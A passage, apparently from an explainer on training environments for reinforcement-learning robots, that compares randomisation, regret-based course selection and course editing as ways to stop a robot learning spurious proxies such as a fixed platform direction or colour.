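| Angle randomised in code | Each `reset` draws a new angle | All 200, in about 94 per cent of episodes |
| Regret-based selection without edits | Driving forward earns the best return in every course, so regret is always 0 | None |
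| Regret-based selection with edits that move platforms | The system keeps edited courses that the robot fails but could solve | More as training continues |

Some of these methods work better together. If Verbalized Sampling produced only two courses with the platform to the side, they would make up 1 per cent of the set, which was too little for ordinary training in the cheese maze. If regret-based selection then devoted half of the training to the courses with the highest regret, and only these two had any, their share of training would rise to about 50 per cent. But the robot might memorise the two courses, so the system should also edit them to produce more.

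Randomising the platform's direction is much simpler once somebody has noticed that it is always the same. Once a program has listed the measured properties that never vary, researchers could change them one at a time while checking that each course remains solvable. Randomising only the direction could leave another proxy in place. If the platform is the only red object in every course, a robot could learn to drive towards anything red, and it would score perfectly with the platform in any direction.
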